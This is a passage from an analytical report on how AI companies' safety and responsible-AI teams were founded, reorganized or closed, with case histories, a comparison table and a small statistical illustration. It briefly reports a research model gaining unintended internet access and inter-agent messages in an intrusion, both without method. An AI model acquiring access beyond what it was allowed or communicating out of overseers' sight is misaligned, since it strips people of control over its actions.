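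Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Simon (2026) interviewed him for NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Some people online dismissed the essay as an act of conscience by someone who had already made his money. His criticism is still unusually relevant here because he led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety rules and did not think a lack of rules was the problem.

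Robinson blamed OpenAI's habit of moving quickly from one launch to the next and fixing problems as they appeared, which the company calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which he believed grow larger as models become more capable. He wanted a level of care closer to that at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

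Releasing products early reveals problems that nobody would find in a laboratory, and it worked fairly well while failures were small. The habit is older than the Preparedness team, and OpenAI's product groups share it. If Robinson is right, the strongest lasting influence on OpenAI's safety work came from the company itself rather than from decisions it made when creating a safety team.

Robinson also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years there. In 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage had co-written, and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors still worked for the company. When people leave this quickly, employees have to pass an unwritten habit on many times within a few years, so written procedures are more likely to last, whatever their quality.

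OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

By then the company had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the controls that followed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must also pass a review before moving from research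 to use by staff, and another before release.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI mainly measured what a model could do and then chose protections to match. The new controls apply earlier, while researchers are still training and testing the model. This looks like reimprinting, since a shock in July forced the company to reconsider its habits and it began adding new routines to its existing procedure. Whether the new routines will last is unknown, because OpenAI has had them for only a few months and probably still remembers why it adopted them.

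### One accountable unit or specialists in every team

TNW gives a fair account of why a company might break up a central risk team. Such a team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers building it. Specialists inside the research teams can see problems earlier and help fix them. In 2026, some of Google's responsibility staff similarly feared that moving out of DeepMind would cut them off from Gemini's developers.

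Specialists working separately may miss dangers that span their fields. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is good at cyberattacks and can also carry out long plans without human direction. An expert on only one of these abilities might consider the model manageable. A central team is more likely to put the two findings together, and regulators, journalists and employees know whom to ask about its conclusion.

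The Hugging Face intrusion does not settle the argument. People close to the systems saw the messages between agents in May but did not realize what they meant, so being near the work was not enough. But OpenAI still had a Preparedness team with its own head that month, and there is no report that the team understood the signs either.

A more serious problem with the current arrangement is the safety teams' lack of independence. Under the July reorganization, they report to an executive who is also responsible for research. When a test could delay a model, the same person has to weigh the test against the delay. A separate Preparedness team would not automatically solve this, since OpenAI's previous one never had the power to block a release.

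OpenAI could leave the specialists who measure risks in the research teams and make one body accountable for the overall judgment about what to do. The Safety Advisory Group already has roughly that job, but the 2025 framework did not name its members, and the leadership can overrule it. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, but the public has no such right. If the leadership rejected a recommendation to delay a model, outsiders might learn of it only from an employee willing to risk dismissal.

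## Ethics and responsible AI teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI was less than eight years old when it created its Preparedness team. Google was about 19 when one of its researchers started an Ethical AI team, and Microsoft was over 40 when it set up its Office of Responsible AI. By then, Google and Microsoft had long-established ways of promoting people, approving products and deciding what researchers could publish. This makes it especially hard to separate a team's own imprint from its company's.

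These teams mostly study products that people already use, so their findings can embarrass a department that earns the company money. DeepMind's early papers on theoretical agents did not carry this risk.

### How Google's Ethical AI team began

Margaret Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 to work full-time on fairness in AI. At Microsoft, Mitchell had worked on software that describes pictures, and noticed that it called a pale-skinned figure a "person" but a dark-skinned one a "Black person".

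Google was nervous about the subject of fairness before Mitchell had a team. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that managers held up the company's first paper on fairness for months while they debated whether to discuss the topic in public. Mitchell's first paper at Google, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, required several rounds of meetings with lawyers.

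In late 2017 Mitchell formed a small ethical AI research group in Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind. Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. Earlier that year, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had published a study of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photo. The services were nearly always right about white men and often wrong about Black women. Several women who had worked at Google Brain warned Gebru that it was hostile to women and people of color. She took the job after Mitchell offered to share the leadership.

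Gebru and Mitchell persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. The team grew to about a dozen people, and Gebru said many of them would not otherwise have worked at Google, or perhaps anywhere in the industry. These early hires influenced what the team published. When Mitchell arrived, most fairness researchers were looking for mathematical definitions of fair treatment, but members of the Ethical AI team wrote papers that drew on critical race theory and questioned the industry's obsession with scale.

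Mitchell and Gebru reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher they came to see as an ally, and Bengio reported to Jeff Dean, Google's head of research. This put them near the top of the research department but gave them no say over product launches. Google also did not regularly provide engineers for their work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself.

The team therefore relied on persuasion. One member noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, and raised it quietly with someone on the project. After more conversations, Gmail stopped suggesting gendered pronouns. The team also invented Model Cards, short documents that describe the conditions in which a model works well or badly, and Google's cloud division adopted them. Its most impressive success was helping to convince Google to offer face recognition only for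 public figures, and only to media customers it had vetted. Google didn't have to follow this advice, and doing so meant giving up potential revenue, because Microsoft and Amazon were selling much less restricted services.

### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Nobody had invited Gebru's team, though two other responsible AI teams attended. A product manager led the discussion of ethics. Google was already leaving Gebru's team out of important conversations before the dispute that ended its leaders' careers there.

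That month Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell and three other members of the team joined them. Their paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", compared a language model to a parrot that repeats words without knowing what they mean. It reviewed earlier studies and included no new experiments. It discussed problems including the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of identifying the biases in a huge collection of text. It mentioned the model BERT, which Google was using in its search engine, more than a dozen times.

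The paper passed Google's internal review, and Dean knew about it by October. But in late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive, told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google team's names. Bengio received a list of objections with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually", was too bleak, and ignored how Google had engineered its own models to avoid the problems. Gebru sent back six pages of replies and asked how to revise the paper.

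The following Tuesday, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she would leave after making sure her team would be stable. In a separate email to a list for women in Google Brain, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day, Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying that a Google manager should not have written parts of the email to the list.

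Google says Gebru resigned, but she says Google fired her. She had offered to leave under certain conditions, but at a later date and after a handover. Google made her leave immediately, so "fired" is the better description.

The reasons are harder to settle. Dean said that the paper fell below Google's standards, partly because one section left out newer work on making models use less energy, and that its authors had not followed the approval process. Many AI researchers found this unconvincing, since authors usually just add a missing citation. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. When MIT Technology Review (2020) interviewed her less than two weeks later, Google declined to comment on what she said.

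Other people at Google suspected a turf battle with responsible AI groups that had closer ties to product teams. Gebru had also argued with managers for two years over how the company treated women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her confrontational. Google told Simonite that managers had been guarded in their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. The paper was probably the trigger for the break and only one of its causes.

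Mitchell then wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept about possible discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) notes that the dismissal came a day after Google announced a restructuring of its AI ethics teams. According to Fortune (2021), the firing was likely to raise more questions about how Google handled employee activism, which also concerned military contracts, sexual harassment and the treatment of contract workers.

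Gebru had previously published criticism of an employer's product without losing her job. She worked at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini released their study, and Microsoft's face service was among those that did badly. She had given her bosses little warning. A product manager asked her some questions, and the research lab then put a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Microsoft was known for keeping its researchers relatively isolated from the business.

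This comparison suggests that a company's habits can matter more than a team's. Gebru was equally willing to voice criticism at both companies, but Google had been treating fairness papers as sensitive since at least 2016. Google also had more at stake. Microsoft could improve a face service by training it on more varied photos, while Google was about to give language models a larger role in search, its most important product.

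### New leadership and the move to DeepMind

Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of what *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes as a new center of expertise in responsible AI. She was to bring together the company's responsible AI teams, including the one Mitchell and Gebru had led. She also sat on an internal panel that reviewed advanced technology.

Croak comes closer than any other successor in these histories to contradicting prediction 2, that a first head limits what successors can do. She began with several teams and a place on a review body, whereas Mitchell and Gebru had led a dozen researchers. But Google created a new post for Croak rather than giving her the old one, so colleagues had less reason to expect her to behave like its previous holders. Companies may be able to escape a position imprint by abolishing the position.

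Prediction 1, that the first mandate survives changes of staff, fits this case poorly. The broad subject survived, and Google said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. But the most distinctive part of the team's mandate had been its independence, and Dean told researchers to expect firmer guidance on the company's goals. A Google source said this would mean more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology.

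The team's methods lasted better than its independence. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that developers increasingly use Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets. Datasheets are a similar form for describing training data, which Gebru had proposed while at Microsoft. Both documents take little work to fill in and neither prevents a product launch, which probably helped them spread.

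In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams from its research department to DeepMind. It had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, a central department where it was investing more in AI product testing. Google said the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level", and that it was also standardizing launch requirements for AI features. The moves were part of a larger reorganization to put most model building in one place and speed up decisions.

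Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reports that Google had recently paused image generation in Gemini after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which chief executive Sundar Pichai called "completely unacceptable". That failure also gave Google good reason to want responsibility staff closer to the people training its models. But in September 2026 Google moved its responsibility team out of DeepMind again.

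Google reorganized this work in 2021, 2024 and 2026, though not always with the same people. Each new arrangement suited the company's priorities at the time, and none of the earlier ones seems to have been hard to undo. This looks more like the influence of current leaders than of founding conditions.

### Two groups at Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was part of the company's AI organization and helped product teams apply its AI principles to their designs, while the Office of Responsible AI wrote rules for the whole company. A former Ethics and Society employee quoted by Rappler recalled that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team then showed them how the principles applied, and wrote rules where there were none.

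Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. Microsoft moved most of the others to different jobs rather than laying them off, according to Gizmodo. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told those who remained that the team was "evolving" and would not go away. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the whole team. Schiffer and Newton (2023) report in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that this was part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

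The team had recently been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. According to Platformer, Montgomery told its members that pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott to get the newest OpenAI models to customers was "very very high". Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently misbehaved in public, and Fortune (2023) wrote that one could easily see the layoffs as the removal of "bothersome friction". According to Futurism's *Ethics Smethics*, Microsoft responded that over six years it had increased the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its principles. Fortune and Microsoft could both be right if the company had more people working on responsible AI overall but fewer whose main job was to question its most urgent project.

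The office had powerful supporters. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported in May that the company planned to hire more people for this work, under a Responsible AI Council that Scott oversaw with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott thus sponsored the program at about the time he was pressing for faster releases. Executives may find it easier to support general rules than a team that objects to a particular product.

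The office was still operating in 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company policies, quotes Microsoft as saying it set up the office to develop and oversee its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building and using AI. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer at the time of the 2023 layoffs, still held that title in September 2026.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much work the rules create. From July 2025 through June 2026, the company supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses. Over 30% of these involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. Product teams evidently encounter the rules all the time. But the figures don't measure how much influence the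 reviews have, since a company can complete 2,500 of them without canceling a launch.

Microsoft also rebuilt the Standard that year to cover agents and other newer systems, while keeping the broad principles behind it. Like DeepMind's technical team, the office kept its purpose while changing its methods. But Crampton, like Legg, never left, so the office's mandate has not been tested under a new head.

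Comparing the two groups is still useful because they belonged to the same company and had the same chief executive in the same year. The comparison supports founding conditions as an explanation, since the group that started with authority to write rules outlasted the one that started by offering help. But by 2023 the office also had better sponsors, and a team of seven is easy to cut. The office's rules may also have been more useful to Microsoft than the team's advice, particularly as governments prepared to regulate AI.

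### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members moved to the group developing generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's members would continue to support responsible AI development. Business Insider had reported earlier that the team had existed since 2019, had little autonomy, and had to negotiate at length with other departments before putting its ideas into practice. By then layoffs had already shrunk the team.

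The team's weak mandate and its end fit the idea that founding conditions matter. The timing of its end fits the rival explanation equally well, because Meta was then rushing to compete with ChatGPT, as Microsoft had rushed to use OpenAI's models. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led responsible AI work at Facebook in its early years, later took over Preparedness at OpenAI, where he had a formal procedure to work with.

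### What staff told interviewers

Interviews with people in such jobs help show whether the three companies were unusual. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States. The researchers recruited participants through personal recommendations and excluded people who did only research. Fourteen of the 26 were working on responsible AI alone, and 11 were doing it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. Colleagues would presumably pay less attention to a junior person with the same concern, and a successor would have to earn that attention again.

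Having a dedicated team did not solve the problem. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff but did not have to follow their advice. Product managers controlled the time and money, and often asked for an ethics review only when a launch was close and changes were expensive. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

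Workers without authority needed the backing of someone who had it. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the team if it got in the way of a launch. Others made friendly contacts in product teams, then lost them when the company reorganized. An intern had three different bosses in three months and could not find out which projects people had already tried. These accounts suggest why many responsible AI teams would have shallow imprints. If a team's influence depends mainly on personal relationships, each reorganization destroys part of it and a successor inherits little.

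The work can also be risky for those who do it. One man who had started his company's AI ethics program told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected that, if something went wrong, he would have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many participants cited Gebru's case as proof of the danger, especially to people from marginalized backgrounds. Google's decision had affected how people at other companies saw their own jobs. Several participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a more recent interview study, described "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of repeatedly raising fairness with colleagues who care more about deadlines.

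Such samples may well be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Frustrated employees may be more willing to talk, but people with the most to lose may stay silent, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased. The studies also include little about how each team began, and most rely on a single interview with each person.

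The review by Deng and colleagues is better for showing change over time because it covers research published from 2019 to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry from the inside, but their employer has an interest in the subject. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Studies since 2023 have more often found specialized jobs, regular tests and written procedures. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, from both periods, reported that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Companies seem to have improved the procedures much more than the standing of the people who carry them out.

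Research outside the United States and Europe is scarcer. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming (trying to make an AI system misbehave before its users do). They too found resistance and inertia inside organizations. More than half of the participants had been doing it for less than a year, so few could have remembered how their teams began.

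### Whether a required process protects a team

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with stricter rules, which required an assessment at the start of a project and, if it found a "sensitive use", approval from a committee. Microsoft uses that phrase, though the study does not name employers. Participants who had such a process mostly liked it, because it caught problems without relying on someone to speak up.

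A team that runs a required process, such as a launch review, probably has some protection, because if the team closes, someone else has to do the review or an executive has to abolish the requirement. When Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, product teams lost useful advice but could launch without it. However, a requirement may protect only the process, not the team. OpenAI kept applying its Preparedness Framework after giving the work to specialists in several teams.

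Its research reputation gave Google's Ethical AI team less protection. Thousands of Google employees and outside experts signed a letter supporting Gebru, nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, and a leading conference on fairness dropped Google as a sponsor. Dean later admitted that the company's reputation had suffered. All of this happened after Gebru's departure and did not get her job back. DeepMind's technical team has lasted much longer with a research mandate, but it had a founder's support and seldom criticized products Google was selling.

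Even when a review process is required and reviewers have full authority over its forms, they can learn little from what people write on them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on meetings observed at one technology organization and interviews with two supporters of its responsible AI program and three data scientists. The study was intended to improve the program's templates and checklists, but it found that getting people to engage with them at all was the bigger problem.

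Having little authority can also narrow the questions a team asks. The 26 AI ethics professionals interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) had little power over products and made progress by presenting their work as a matter of regulation or product quality. This left little room for moral questions that concerned neither. Google's Ethical AI team had asked whether the industry should build ever-larger language models, which does not fit easily into a review of one product. In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups wanted people at many levels of a company to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. Microsoft's office has lasted, but readers cannot tell from its published review counts whether it has ever had that much power.

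## Comparing the cases: founding conditions against other explanations

Microsoft closed a team that gave advice and kept an office that wrote rules. Several explanations fit that one contrast, so the table compares twelve teams. "Unknown" means no public account settles the point, and "disputed" means accounts conflict.

| Team | Mandate | First head | Early resources | Decision rights | Early sponsor | Survival | Resources against promise | Continuity of work | Influence |
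|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind technical safety (about 2016) | Research on advanced AI | Unknown | Small staff | None known | Shane Legg | Yes | No known promise | Yes | Runs safety framework; no known stopped release |
| DeepMind responsibility (origin unclear) | Model tests, social effects | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, outside DeepMind since September 2026 | Unknown | Too early to tell | Unknown |
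| OpenAI's first safety group (2016) | Research on AI accidents | Dario Amodei | Three people in 2017 | None known | Holden Karnofsky, on the board from 2017 | Partly | No known promise | Human feedback yes; interpretability mostly no | Strong while Amodei directed research |
| Superalignment (2023) | Align superintelligence in four years | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | 20% pledge, meaning disputed | None known | Sutskever | Closed May 2024 | Disputed; sources say far below | Partly | None known |
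| Preparedness (2023) | Measure dangerous abilities | Aleksander Mądry | Unknown | Advice, no veto | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Yes | Framework may have slowed one model |
| AGI Readiness (date unclear) | Advise on readiness | Miles Brundage | Unknown | Advice only | Unknown | Closed October 2024 | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment (2024) | Promote the mission | Joshua Achiam | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Closed early 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
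| Anthropic's research teams (2021) | Alignment, interpretability | Chris Olah for interpretability | Unknown | Unknown | The co-founders | Yes | No known promise | Yes | Evidence for Risk Reports; effect unknown |
| Google Ethical AI (2017) | Fairness research | Margaret Mitchell | No regular engineers | None over launches | Samy Bengio, in time | Merged into a larger center in 2021 | No known promise | Methods yes; independence no | Some product changes |
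| Microsoft Ethics and Society (date unclear) | Help product teams apply principles | Unknown | About 30 people by 2020 | Mostly advice | Unknown | Closed March 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI (date unclear) | Write company rules | Natasha Crampton | Unknown | Sets rules and reviews | Unknown; Brad Smith and Kevin Scott by 2023 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Many reviews; effect unknown |
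| Meta Responsible AI (2019) | Responsible AI | Probably Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Unknown | Little autonomy | Unknown | Split up November 2023 | Unknown | Unclear | Little known |

Four of the twelve teams clearly survive and five have closed. The fate of the other three depends on what counts as the same team. Only Superalignment had a public, quantified promise of resources, so nobody can compare the teams on that outcome. The influence column matters most for safety, but it has nearly as little data.

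The gaps are also systematic, because sponsors tend to appear in the record when they were famous or when a team's members wrote about them. Some teams marked "unknown" probably had a sponsor whom no journalist mentioned.

### How the four predictions fare

The first prediction was that a team's original mandate survives changes of staff. DeepMind's technical team fits it best. OpenAI's work on Preparedness also fits, because the company kept measuring dangerous abilities under three successive heads. Google's Ethical AI team fits badly, because it kept its subject but lost its independence when its leaders changed. Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment also count against the prediction, since OpenAI ended each team at about the time its head left or changed jobs. Anthropic's interpretability group and Microsoft's office are not yet evidence either way, because Olah and Crampton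 are still there.

The second prediction, about first heads and their successors, combined two ideas for which the evidence differs. Personal influence nearly always left with the person who had it. Leike did not inherit Amodei's, Schulman did not inherit Sutskever's, and Mądry's successors apparently did not inherit his. But no case clearly shows a position imprint. Marian Croak at Google began with more authority than Mitchell and Gebru had ever had, although her post was new. Most of the other posts may not have lasted long enough for colleagues to form firm expectations.

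Departures tended to accompany broken founding arrangements, as the third prediction says. Superalignment is the best example, and some of Google's responsibility staff asked to stay in DeepMind when their team moved. At Anthropic, all seven co-founders remained after the company dropped its promise to pause, but they were running the company and so had little reason to leave over the change. A larger difficulty for the prediction is that AI researchers change jobs constantly. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counts more than 50 researchers and engineers who left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after his rocket company SpaceX bought it. xAI had hardly any safety arrangements to overturn, so people can leave an AI company in large numbers for other reasons.

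The fourth prediction, that methods and rules outlast organizational units, holds for human feedback, Model Cards and much of the Preparedness Framework, but fails for promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and DeepMind still had their safety researchers at the time, so at those two companies the team outlasted the rule. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 are the main case of a company making large sacrifices under a written threshold, but OpenAI also had a recent security failure to respond to.

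### xAI, a company with a thin start

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he promised it would be safer than OpenAI, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Anthropic's founders had started with a similar aim two years earlier, but xAI assigned far fewer people to it. For most of 2025, xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as someone using the Grok chatbot to build cyberweapons, had two or three members, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. These figures come from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that relies on internal documents and former employees, some of them anonymous.

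In early December 2025, three of the senior people responsible for safety and model behavior at xAI announced they were leaving. That month the company built its image editor into X, Musk's social network. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". When Musk reorganized xAI in February 2026, none of its four core areas was safety. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told the staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

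The later record is mixed. In July the Future of Life Institute still saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In September SpaceX said its new Grok 4.7 had set records on two tests of whether a model blocks dangerous biology and hacking requests, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state has sued over sexual images of real children, alleging that Musk's companies ignored warnings from staff.

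One early norm at xAI did not last, even though the company's weak start and later poor record look like an imprint. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI first told several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, soon after Musk returned to the office and began pressing for more users. The norm was about two years old when it gave way to what the current leader wanted. xAI also began recruiting safety staff after the scandal, so its small first team did not prevent later growth.

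xAI and Anthropic both started with safety as a stated aim, which is a good reason to judge a team's founding by its staff and powers and to give the announcement little weight.

### Four rival explanations

A sponsor's current power explains several outcomes that founding conditions do not. Most of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's access to computing resources got worse after Sutskever lost his standing, and Google moved its responsibility team a month after Hassabis stepped back. DeepMind's ethics board is an exception, because it failed even though Hassabis and Legg both wanted it and stayed.

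This explanation can easily become circular, because one can always conclude that a sponsor who failed to save a team lacked power. A fair test would rate the sponsor's power beforehand, using rank and control over budgets. In July 2023 Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, so Superalignment's prospects would have looked excellent by this test. Only a rating updated after the board crisis would have predicted the team's end. On this account, the team's survival depended on how long Sutskever would keep his power, which neither the team nor its recruits could have known.

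Competition after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 came too late to explain some of the best-known cases. Google forced out Gebru in 2020 and Mitchell in 2021, and Microsoft cut most of Ethics and Society in October 2022. In the year after the release, OpenAI created Superalignment and Preparedness, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and DeepMind's technical team grew quickly. Competition evidently led to new safety teams as well as closures. It also cannot explain on its own why Microsoft treated two groups so differently while facing the same rivals.

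Competition explains the retreat from promises much better than founding conditions do. A Future of Life Institute reviewer observed that developers' frameworks do not require strict application when competitors lack similar practices. If every company includes that exception, each can cite the others to justify applying its own framework less strictly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the report as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

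Growth and stock-market plans are harder to separate from competition, because the companies preparing to sell shares were also competing with one another. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause eight months before it filed to go public, which fits the idea that investors' interests weaken safety rules. But less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when bad news for investors would have been especially awkward, it announced a training delay of at least six weeks. Microsoft and Meta had been public companies for years when they cut their teams, so a coming listing cannot explain those decisions, though ordinary cost-cutting might.

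Listings have a more plausible effect on who stays. Employees with shares have a reason to stay until they can sell, and people elsewhere have a reason to join a company that is about to list. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported that half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, which could complicate SpaceX's plans to list. Anyone studying departures from safety teams in 2026 would need to know when employees could sell their shares.

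Imitation may explain why the teams look alike. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Meta lists a team with "Preparedness" in its name, the word OpenAI had chosen for a team in 2023. Companies can also copy the reasons others give for closing a team. OpenAI defended closing Superalignment by saying that safety work belongs throughout the company. Google and Meta had made the same argument when they broke up their own teams.

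Copying is hard to tell apart from a shared response to the same pressure. Wording helps, because two companies under pressure might both write rules but would be unlikely to choose the same unusual term independently. But new laws can also make documents similar without any copying, and five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. To the extent that companies did copy each other, the twelve teams provide fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence.

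### Leavers, hindsight and small numbers

People who leave in anger supply much of the detail in these histories. Without Leike's public complaint and Kahn's anonymous sources, Superalignment would look like a team that published good papers and then merged into a larger department. A team with the same problems and more discreet members might leave no public record except a founding announcement. Meta's team may be an example. Much of its row in the table is blank, and the Future of Life Institute criticizes the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

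Former xAI employees disagree about what their founder wanted. In a lawsuit reported by Claims Journal, the engineer Devin Kim says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. He says Musk expected proper safety testing and blames a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, for flouting Musk's instructions. The Decoder relays the opposite account from an anonymous former employee, who said Musk saw safety measures as censorship. The same person said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", whereas the *Post* found a team of two or three. Kim's claims are unproven, and the suit came three days before SpaceX's planned listing, when it was likely to attract the most attention. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that an engineer who had worked at xAI also testified to New York's city council that October. The public has heard far more from xAI's critics than from any safety staff who thought their work was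 going well.

Most accounts also date from after the outcome. Once OpenAI had closed Superalignment, former members had reason to remember early refusals of computing power and forget requests that succeeded. Founding announcements predate the outcome, but companies write them to impress people. The two kinds of source are therefore biased in opposite directions, but averaging them does not produce a neutral account.

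A team's survival is also weak evidence of its effect. Google's Ethical AI team lasted about three years under its first leaders and helped persuade the company to restrict face recognition. Some teams that still exist have no documented effect as large as that.

With so few teams, a single judgment can decide the result. Consider a purely hypothetical set of nine teams, of which four had a strong sponsor at the start and five did not. All four sponsored teams survive, and so does one of the others. Now suppose that sponsorship makes no difference. There are 126 ways to pick which four of the nine teams had sponsors, and in only five of them do all four picks fall among the five survivors. The one-sided Fisher exact probability, meaning the chance of a result at least this favorable to sponsorship if sponsorship had no effect, is

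$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{9}{4}} = \frac{5}{126} \approx 0.04$$

Researchers often treat a probability below 0.05 as noteworthy. But suppose one sponsored team had merged into another department, and a second researcher codes it as not surviving. Three of the four sponsored teams now survive, along with one of the five others, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{4}{4}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{9}{4}} = \frac{20+1}{126} = \frac{21}{126} \approx 0.17$$

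Changing one label, without changing anything about the teams themselves, made a noteworthy result unremarkable. Several labels in the real cases could also go either way. It is unclear whether Preparedness still exists, and Sutskever was a strong sponsor in July 2023 but powerless by December. The calculation also treats the teams as independent, although five of the twelve in the table belonged to OpenAI.

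### Whether outside ratings can rank the teams

The Future of Life Institute's index seems to make up for the missing information about influence. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey. On a scale where an A+ is 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Anthropic, which made safety a founding aim and hired people to work on it, came first and xAI came seventh, roughly as an explanation based on founding conditions would predict.

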